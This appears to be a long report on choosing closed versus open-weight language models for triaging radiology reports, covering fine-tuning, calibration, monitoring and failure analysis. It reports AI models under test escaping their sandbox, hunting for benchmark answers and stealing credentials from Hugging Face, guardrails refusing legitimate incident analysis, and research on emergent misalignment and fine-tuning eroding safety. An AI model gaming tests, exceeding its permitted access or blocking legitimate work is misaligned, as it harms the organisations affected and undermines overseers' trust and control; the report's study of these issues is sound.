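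Reinforcement learning requires a grader rather than example answers. The grader is a program or another model that scores each answer, typically from 0 to 1 in OpenAI's version. In a common form of the method, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. If every answer scores zero, none is above average, so training has no answer to reinforce. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* therefore requires that the model already succeed sometimes, and also that the right answer be hard to guess. The hospital's task currently fails the second condition, because "not critical" is the right answer for 95% of reports. Staff could address this by requiring the model to name the finding and quote the sentence, and having the grader penalize a miss much more than a false alarm.

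For a yes-or-no label with plenty of past examples, supervised training is the obvious place to start.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a fixed scaling number. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W holds. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged.

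The trained numbers form an adapter, a small file that the hospital can store separately and remove to get the original model back. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so it is useless if that model is no longer available.

According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less data, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), however, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when the adapters covered all the model's layers. A few thousand labelled radiology reports would count as a small dataset.

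### What the customer controls

| | Closed model, provider's service | Open-weight model, managed tuning service | Open-weight model, hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those the provider lists | Those the service lists | Any that the licence and hardware allow |
| Method and settings | The provider's menu | A menu, or the customer's own training code | Any |
| Screening | Provider may reject the data or block the result | Depends on the service | Only the hospital's own |
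| Tuned weights | Stay with the provider | Customer can download them from some services | Hospital keeps them |
| Base model retired | Tuned model stops working | Stops on that service, but can move if the customer has the files | Nothing changes |

Providers of closed models may offer few fine-tuning options. When OpenAI opened reinforcement tuning to the public, it covered only one model, o4-mini, and only tasks with a single exchange, as *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes. By contrast, Tinker, a Thinking Machines service for tuning open-weight models, lets customers write their own training loop and loss function in Python, while the company supplies the hardware (VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*). Customers can then download the trained weights.

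After training, OpenAI checks each tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. Radiology reports describe stabbings and suicide attempts, so a hospital that tunes a model on them could conceivably fail this check even though its data is legitimate. The hospital would learn which category it had failed but could not overrule the decision. Providers restrict tuning partly because people can use it to remove a model's guardrails.

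### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. As late as 2025 the company was recommending it to businesses as the "tailored option". On 7 May 2026 it told developers that the service would close in stages. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned can no longer start |
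| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |

Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists five models that customers can tune. Two of them, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, which ended reinforcement tuning because only o4-mini supported it. The other three, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and a version of GPT-4o, shut down on 14 January 2027 along with all their tuned versions. A model tuned on the last permitted day would be usable for about a week.

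OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, giving three months' notice instead of the six months its policy normally provides. A hospital that had planned its retesting around six months' notice would have lost half its time.

In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said it was making the change because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", it wrote, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, thinks fine-tuning does work but costs too much and takes too long compared with better prompts and quality control.

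Customers objected. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another complained that prices had risen sharply in 2026 with OpenAI's new models, and guessed that the company was short of computing power. A customer in a second thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the decision undercut the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

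Better prompting can't be the only reason demand for fine-tuning fell, though. OpenAI's public list of tunable models never included any GPT-5 family model, so customers had to choose between a tuned older model and an untuned newer one. Many would pick the newer one even if they would have liked to tune it.

### What the others offer

Google, by contrast, is expanding its tuning options. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record supervised tuning for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement tuning has been in preview in Google's web console since September. All four models belong to the faster, cheaper Flash line. As of 23 November, Google had not announced tuning for Gemini 4, its strongest family.

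Google's customers have had trouble with model retirements too. In spring 2026, a customer running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* how to plan for that model's shutdown, then scheduled for 17 June. No successor could be tuned at the time. Tuning became generally available for a successor four months after that date, but not for a Pro model.

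Customers can effectively no longer fine-tune Anthropic's models. Amazon made Claude 3 Haiku tunable in November 2024 and described its Bedrock platform as the only managed service for tuning Claude (AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists no other Claude model. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon moved Claude 3 Haiku to "Legacy" status on 10 March 2026, which rules out new tuning jobs, and on 10 September removed it from the only region where customers could tune it. Sawers was therefore already out of date in May when he named Claude on Bedrock as an alternative to OpenAI.

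Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, where it has offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini since 2025. It sets separate retirement dates for fine-tuned models, so a customer leaving OpenAI's service should check Microsoft's dates before abandoning a model.

More open-weight models are becoming available for fine-tuning. In February 2026, Amazon added reinforcement tuning for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen to Bedrock (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). In March it added twelve open-weight models to SageMaker, its machine-learning platform (AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July and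 made it tunable on Tinker the same day. The company concedes, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Inkling is not the strongest model available, but recommends it as a base for customisation.

Managed services retire open-weight models as well. By 30 September 2026, every Llama model on Amazon's tuning list was either unavailable or classed as Legacy, so Bedrock accepts no new tuning jobs for them. Unlike with a closed model, anyone can still download Llama 3.1 and tune it elsewhere.

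### Has prompting made tuning unnecessary?

OpenAI's argument is strongest where tuning was used to control the format and style of a model's answers. If the hospital wants every answer to begin with "critical" or "not critical", a current model will do that when told to. Prompting also works better than tuning for facts that change. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so staff can update the hospital's list of critical findings by editing one document.

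Tuning still has an advantage when the model needs many examples. At Claude Fable 5.1's price, adding 50 sample reports of 500 tokens each to every request would cost $0.25 per request, or $50,000 a year for 200,000 reports, before any discount for repeated text. A tuned model has already learned from the examples, so requests don't need to include them.

Whether the tuned model is also more accurate depends on the task. The clearest evidence that it can be comes from *Lawma* (2025), in which Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 260 classification tasks that legal scholars perform on US court opinions. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, tuned on these tasks, averaged about 80% accuracy, compared with 63% for GPT-4 working from instructions alone. The researchers later reported that small tuned models also beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually with a few hundred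 to a thousand labelled examples.

Reinforcement learning has done something similar for code. In *Kevin*, Carlo Baronio and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight QwQ-32B on 180 tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors. The share of correct programs rose from 56% to 82%. On average they ran 1.10 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 0.78 times for those from OpenAI's o4-mini. The task suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can run and time each program.

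The closest medical example is *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Cong Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on finding mistakes in chest X-ray reports. The study used 1,656 synthetic reports and 614 others, half of them real and half altered to contain errors. The best model was a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.78 out of a possible 1, still far too low for hospital use.

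Training on a whole field has a weaker record than training on one task. Google's MedGemma 27B (2025), an open-weight model trained on medical material, scored 87.7% on the 1,273 questions of MedQA. DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, scored up to three points higher without medical specialisation.

These results make sense if tuning mainly teaches local conventions. A legal scholar's coding rules are hard to guess and tedious to explain, so a few hundred examples help a great deal. A larger model already has general medical knowledge. The hospital's task is in between, because staff can write down most of what counts as critical, but not all the ways radiologists hint at it.

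All these comparisons are also getting old. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini are far behind the current models, and the gaps may have closed or reversed since. Researchers may also put more effort into tuning their own model than into prompting its rivals. I would not choose on published scores alone when the hospital can run both candidates on the same reports.

A comparison of the tuned and prompted models should count the reports on which they disagree. Suppose the tuned model catches 12 critical findings that the prompted one misses, and misses 2 that the prompted one catches. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split of 12 to 2 or worse in either direction would happen about 1.3% of the time. A split of 8 to 6 would be very weak evidence that one model is better.

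### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

A model's refusals and other safe behavior come from training, and further training can weaken them even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them with 330 harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. A developer who tested only the intended task would not have noticed this increase.

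Those models are obsolete, but the problem remains. Some of the damage seems avoidable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Minseon Kim and colleagues reduced unsafe answers after tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, without hurting performance on the task. They counted unsafe answers with a keyword search, which is crude. Still, the result favours open weights, because a customer of a closed service can change only the settings the provider offers.

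In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores after tuning varied surprisingly with details that should not matter. This implies that a good result for one tuned model is weak evidence that the next is safe, even if staff used the same procedure, so the hospital has to test the exact model file it will use.

Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests is useful even when it only reads radiology reports, because refusal is the easiest behavior to measure. Tuning could also weaken other behaviors the hospital relies on, such as treating patients alike whatever their ethnicity, or ignoring a line in a report that tells the reader to mark it normal. It also carries a risk of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's 13 categories cover none of this, and the company advises customers to run their own evaluations.

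### A retest sequence for the hospital

1. Divide the reports by patient, so that nobody's reports appear in both the training set and a test set. Lock away a fair sample containing 2,995 critical reports for the final test. The training set does not have to be a fair sample, so it can include findings that someone phoned through, as long as staff add known misses and ordinary reports.
2. Run the untuned model, with the best available prompt, on a separate comparison set.
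3. Tune the model, save several checkpoints and choose between them on the comparison set. If none clearly beats the untuned model, stop here.
4. Give both versions the 1,000 pairs of reports that differ only in a patient's age, and similar pairs for sex and ethnicity. A verdict that changes only after tuning points to something the training data taught.
5. Give both versions a standard set of harmful requests, and some awkward reports: an empty one, one with two patients' text mixed together, one with an instruction hidden in it.
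6. Fix the base model, adapter, numerical precision and instructions. Staff who plan to merge the adapter into the base weights or quantise the result must do it now, because both change the numbers.
7. Run the 2,995 critical reports once. If the model fails, collect new reports before trying again.
8. Run it silently alongside normal work before anyone relies on it.

With a closed model, the hospital can follow all of these steps except part of the sixth, because it must rely on the provider to keep the base model and precision fixed. It must also upload its training reports.

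The final test limits how often the hospital can retrain. A fresh test every quarter would require 11,980 critical reports a year, but the hospital produces 10,000.

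## Features that depend on control of the model

Once the hospital has tested and fixed its model, staff have to decide what to do with each answer. If they knew how likely an answer was to be wrong, they could send the doubtful reports to a radiologist. The probabilities a model computes when it chooses each token can help estimate this, but many closed APIs no longer return them. Many also no longer offer several other features that careful users want.

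### Log-probabilities as a measure of confidence

Suppose the model must label a report "critical" or "not critical". If it gives "critical" a log-probability of −3.5, the probability is e^(−3.5), or about 0.03. The model will answer "not critical", and staff can keep 0.03 as the report's score.

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 3% of reports scoring 0.03 turn out to be critical. Training a model to chat can make its scores less calibrated. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that such training widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful if reports with missed findings tend to score higher than routine ones, because staff mainly need to know which reports to read first.

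Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of a token the user chooses, though some return probabilities for the text they produce. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to stop requesting log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. With the other GPT-6 models in the guide, the hospital must choose between reasoning and log-probabilities.

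Reasoning makes log-probabilities less informative, even with open weights. After a model has written 500 words concluding that a report is routine, it will give "not critical" a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was unsound. Staff can instead run the report ten times, with settings that let the answers vary, and count how often the verdict changes. This works through any API but costs ten times as much. It is also coarse, since a model with a 1% chance of answering "critical" gives ten identical answers 90% of the time.

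### Confidence stated in words

If staff ask a model how sure it is, the figure it writes may not match its output probabilities because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, it has no direct access to them. It generates "95%" one token at a time, like any other text. For example, it could give "not critical" a probability of 0.7 and then write that it is 95% sure.

Log-probabilities have a different flaw because they depend on wording as well as meaning. If a model is certain that a report is routine but is equally likely to write "not critical" or "no urgent finding", each phrase gets only about half the probability.

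In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence that chat models stated on trivia and science questions was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with half the error. However, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly chose multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The hospital can't use such round numbers to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of a critical finding from a 1 in 10,000 chance, as it needs to.

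### Confidence scores as a product

Since September 2026, several companies have offered "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a score instead of text. OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on 6 October and to everyone on 22 October. It can return the probability that a condition is true, a choice from a list, or a rating against a rubric, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Google followed on 11 November with a service that Choi and Yu (2026) describe as calibrated in *Gemini Decisions API*. According to Willison (2026) in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output, so scoring the hospital's 200,000 reports would cost about $10 a year.

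Buyers should check a model's confidence scores on their own data. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports how well Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, sorted the messages into 77 types. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it gave a confidence of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it gave one between 0.6 and 0.7.

Some scores may also be too coarse to rank reports. If every unflagged report scores 0.0, staff can't tell from the scores which ones are doubtful. *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026) reports Willison's finding that Jev and OpenAI's model answered yes-or-no questions with exactly 1.0 or 0.0, while Google's gave values such as 0.92 and 0.05. This is a secondhand account of a small trial, but the hospital can easily check it.

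### Setting a confidence threshold

Reviewers can find errors faster by checking the least confident answers. By Islam's figures, a hundred answers from the 0.6–0.7 confidence band would contain about 56 errors, compared with two or three among a hundred answers at 1.0, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

Handing over doubtful cases in this way is called selective prediction, and it can create a lot of work. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv held an image classifier's error rate to 2% by having it give no answer for a little over 40% of pictures. They counted an answer as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The same share of the hospital's reports would be more than 80,000 a year, or about 220 a day.

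The hospital's workload could be much smaller because most reports are clearly routine. Suppose the model misses 50 critical findings a year, or one in 200, and a radiologist reads every unflagged report whose score for "critical" is above a threshold. The table uses invented but well-calibrated scores and assumes the radiologist catches every finding.

| Radiologist reads unflagged reports scoring at least | Reports to read each year | Critical findings still missed |
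|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 210 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 610 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 2,610 | 3 |

A threshold of 0.01 meets the limit of 10 misses and adds fewer than two reports a day to read. Each further reduction in the threshold yields fewer missed findings per report read. The first 60 reports include 18 missed findings, but lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 means reading 2,000 more reports to find six.

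The plan fails if the model makes many of its mistakes with high confidence. Jev was wrong on one in 40 of its most confident answers. If 20 of the 50 missed reports scored below 0.001, no threshold in the table would bring the misses below 20. To find those 20, the radiologist would have to start reading the other 187,000 or so unflagged reports.

Recalibrating the scores would not fix this. Islam cut Jev's calibration error by a third with a "temperature" fitted on 50 labelled messages. For a yes-or-no score p, the method divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant temperature T and converts the result back into a probability. If T is 2, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.97. The new scores are easier to interpret, but the reports stay in the same order, so a radiologist who reads the 610 highest-scoring reports still reads the same 610.

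Decision models often come with a default threshold of 0.5, which can be badly wrong. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.3 would separate them perfectly, but the default would catch none of the failures. OpenAI's guide, quoted in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026), advises customers to set thresholds using labelled examples from their application.

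The hospital would need many labelled examples to choose the threshold. In a set with 2,000 critical reports, a model that misses one in 200 would miss only about ten, so the choice would depend on those ten reports. Staff should then fix the threshold and test the model and the review rule together on the 2,995 critical reports set aside for the final test.

### Output that follows a grammar

The hospital's software also needs answers in a format it can read, which constrained decoding can provide. Before each token is chosen, the decoding software works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The format can be a list of permitted labels or a full grammar, such as that of a programming language.

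Closed models are good at holding an answer to a format the customer defines. OpenAI supports this feature, called Structured Outputs, throughout the GPT-6 family. The hospital would gain little from having the weights for this purpose, unless it also wanted to see the probabilities. In a forum thread, *message.output_text.logprobs is empty when Structured Outputs (json_schema) is enabled in Responses API*, a customer complained that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned no log-probabilities when their output had to follow a format.

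Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "critical", 0.08 to "not critical" and 0.90 to "The", as the start of a sentence. If the format allows only the two labels, their probabilities are rescaled to 0.2 and 0.8. The answer "not critical" then looks fairly confident, even though the two labels together had only a tenth of the original probability. A hospital with the weights could see the original probabilities and investigate what the model would have written without the restriction, which might have been "The report is blank".

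A format guarantees only that the answer is readable. With just two labels, a model must choose one even for an empty report, so the hospital should add a third, such as "cannot tell", and have a radiologist read the reports given that label. The software can also number the sentences in each report and require the model to return one of those numbers instead of a quotation. This prevents the model from inventing a sentence, though it may still pick the wrong one. Both measures work with closed models.

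### Monitors that read activations

The linear probes that auditors use to search for faults can also run on every report. A probe that reads 5,000 activations needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 27 billion weights needs roughly 27 billion, so the probe adds almost no computation. It can also raise an alarm before the model has finished its answer.

The hospital could use the model's activations to detect unfamiliar reports. Staff would record the activations on the test reports, calculate their average and spread, and choose a boundary that contains 99% of the test reports. Any new report outside the boundary would go to a radiologist, which would mean about 2,000 reports a year if incoming reports stayed similar to the test reports. If the share outside the boundary rose from 1% to 10% in a week, staff could check for a new template or scanner.

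*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) reports that probes, developed as monitors to detect misuse of Google's models, often did badly on long inputs when they had been trained on short ones. The hospital should therefore include its longest reports when it tests a monitor.

According to Michaelov and colleagues, no closed model gives customers access to its internal states, but providers run their own monitors. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes checks that can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review when agents use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built these checks to catch misbehaving agents, so they are unlikely to help with misread radiology reports. A hospital using a closed model could run a small open-weight model alongside it to look for unfamiliar reports. This would detect changes in the reports, but not in how the closed model handles them.

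### Steering in daily use

Steering adds a chosen direction d to the model's activations h, with a strength set by α:

h′ = h + αd

The hospital might find a direction in the model's activations associated with urgency and add a little of it whenever the model processes a report, so that the model flags more reports.

Steering requires the weights or a special research API. Customers of closed models can change only their instructions and the settings the provider offers. However, steering is a poor reason to choose an open model for this job. A direction rarely corresponds to one concept alone, so adding it can change other behaviour, much as steering towards honesty produced false confessions in the auditing experiments. Lowering the confidence threshold also produces more flags, without changing the model's calculations.

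### Hidden reasoning

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. With an open-weight model, the hospital can save the whole trace and search it with a simple program. If the trace mentions a haemorrhage but the verdict is "not critical", a nurse can read the report. This would catch findings that the model wrote down and then dismissed, but not those missing from the trace.

OpenAI hides the raw trace and lets customers request a summary instead. A summary may convey the general argument but could leave out the one mention of a haemorrhage that the program was searching for.

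OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces from users with o1-preview in September 2024. It gave competitive advantage as one reason, since traces make a model easier to copy. OpenAI also wanted to use the traces to monitor its models. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished reasoning.

OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the same release, according to a post in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Log-probabilities also help people trying to copy a model, because they expose its final layer and let the copy learn more from each question than it would from the answer alone.

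These are sensible reasons to withhold scores for an entire vocabulary, but much weaker reasons to withhold one probability per radiology report, which would be of little use to someone trying to copy the model. The new decision APIs show that providers are willing to sell this more limited output.

### Running without a connection

A hospital can run an open-weight model on a machine with no outside connection. Staff download the weights on another computer, check their hash and carry them to the machine on a drive. They bring in security updates the same way. Patient text cannot leak to a provider, and a broken internet link does not stop the work. The hospital still needs a spare machine, because it has no provider to switch to when its hardware fails.

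A few customers can get closed models on these terms. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on hardware in the customer's own building, disconnected from the internet if necessary. In early 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon to deploy its models in classified environments (OpenAI, 2026). Such arrangements suit governments and very large companies better than a single hospital.

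Most customers of closed models instead get legal and technical promises about an online service. According to OpenAI's changelog, in October 2026 the company let administrators of eligible organisations use their account settings to accept its standard agreement for handling US patient data. Customers can also choose the region where some models process their data. These terms may be enough if the hospital's main concern is whether it may lawfully send reports to a provider, but they do not help when the connection is down.

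### When guardrails block the work

A closed model can also refuse a task even when it is running normally. This happened to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026, while it was investigating an attack on its systems.

The attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill they were trying to pass. They got out of their restricted environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software Artifactory. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July.

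The models got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the machines that process uploads, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but found no tampering with the public models.

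Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring had picked up signs of the attack. To find out what the intruder had done, responders had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed and some of which were decoys. Going through the log by hand would have taken days, so the team turned to language models.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with leading closed models, through their commercial APIs. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The guardrails treated analysing an exploit as if it were launching one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

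The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran a quantised copy on its own servers. Within hours, the team had used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The attack data, including the credentials, never left the company's systems. Z.ai had released the model only in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It says this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its feedback to the providers. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and this is one incident at a company with unusual expertise and plenty of hardware. Even so, it is good evidence that guardrails can fail a legitimate user during an incident. One case cannot show whether open models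 help defenders more than attackers.

Closed providers do offer vetted defenders more freedom. By May 2026, OpenAI was already reducing refusals for verified defenders doing work such as malware analysis, according to ice-ice-bear (2026). On 7 August, it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak, which its changelog describes:

- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models for tasks that include incident response and malware analysis.
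- Daybreak Red requires separate approval and adds models trained for security work, for example to reproduce a vulnerability or test a system by attacking it.

OpenAI released a newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Anthropic likewise reserves its Mythos models for vetted partners.

A programme like Daybreak Blue covers the kind of analysis Hugging Face needed, but an organisation has to apply before an attack. The provider still receives the data, including any stolen passwords in the logs. A hospital could enrol its security team and also keep an open-weight model ready.

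Refusals matter for radiology too, because reports describe stabbings, overdoses and injuries to children. If guardrails blocked one in every 1,000 critical reports and the software treated a missing answer as "not critical", refusals would use up the hospital's whole allowance for misses. Staff should count every refusal in the 2,995-report test as a miss unless the software sends that report straight to a radiologist. An open-weight model may also have been trained to refuse some requests, but the hospital can be sure that nobody will suddenly add a new filter.

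## Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose the hospital's model misses a brain haemorrhage in June, two months after the hospital began relying on it. Staff have to find out why. Researchers who study language models face the same task, and they have worked out in some detail when access to a model is too limited to find the cause of a failure.

### Three obstacles to an explanation

Michaelov and colleagues set out three problems that can invalidate a conclusion drawn from a closed model.

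The model served under a given name may have changed since the experiment, in which case the result holds only for the runs that produced it.

The credit assignment problem arises because a closed service usually contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions, filters, web search, a calculator and an undisclosed rule for picking tokens. A customer sees only the combined result, and so may be unable to tell whether a correct sum came from the model or the calculator, or whether the model or a filter caused the service to miss a haemorrhage.

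The information restriction problem arises when the service withholds numbers that a researcher needs. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves", which is odd but would work, and "water", which would not. The model's most likely answer might be "clothes", and that would not show which of the other two is more probable.

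They reach these verdicts for different research aims:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that something can happen | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only with a fixed version | Yes |
| Compare models | Only with fixed versions and no hidden components | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only with all three problems solved | Yes |
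| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The conditions in the middle rows are theoretical for now, since Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that meets them. The table is also stricter than a hospital needs in one respect, because a buyer wants the whole service to flag critical findings and need not care which component flags them. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate a closed service as a complete product if its version were fixed, but could not explain its behaviour. The credit assignment problem therefore becomes very important when staff try to explain why the service missed a finding, though it hardly matters for counting misses.

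### A failure found through an API

Emergent misalignment is a good test of these verdicts, because people with very different access have studied it.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers whose code contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes.

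How often this happened depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. They had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better guide to how widespread the problem was. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the rate on the eight questions was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

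Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the context in which the assistant supplied the code must also have mattered.

An API was enough for all of this. The researchers wanted to prove that something could happen, and they controlled the training examples, so they could change one thing and train again. But they could not see what the training had changed inside GPT-4o. Nobody will be able to repeat the experiment through OpenAI's service, either, after the last GPT-4o model that can be fine-tuned there shuts down in January 2027.

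### What open weights added

In June 2025, two groups analysed the effect using open-weight models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises both studies. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In a model with 14 billion, 40% of answers were misaligned, while 99% stayed coherent. They could produce the effect by training only a rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix, which is about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make.

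Anna Soligo and colleagues then looked for the change in the activations. They recorded a tuned model's activations h during misaligned and aligned answers, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(h during misaligned answers) − mean(h during aligned answers)

Adding v to the original model's activations made it misaligned. To remove v, they subtracted the part of each activation that lay along it:

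h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v

Removing v made many tuned models better behaved, including models not used to find it. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a probe gives, because removing a pattern that merely accompanied the misbehaviour would have changed nothing.

### What OpenAI could see

Wang and colleagues work at OpenAI, so they could look inside GPT-4o itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its activations, then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

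1. Run both versions on prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, and record how active each feature is on average.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each one. Keep those that make the original model misbehave when strengthened and the tuned model behave when weakened.
4. Read the documents in which the remaining features are most active.

Of the ten remaining features, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthened the imitation, because imitating these characters made those answers more probable. The imitation also affected everything else the model wrote.

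OpenAI's researchers also had access to models and text that outsiders did not. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning causes misalignment only by wearing away safety training. They could also read o3-mini's raw reasoning, where the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared after training that rewarded bad answers.

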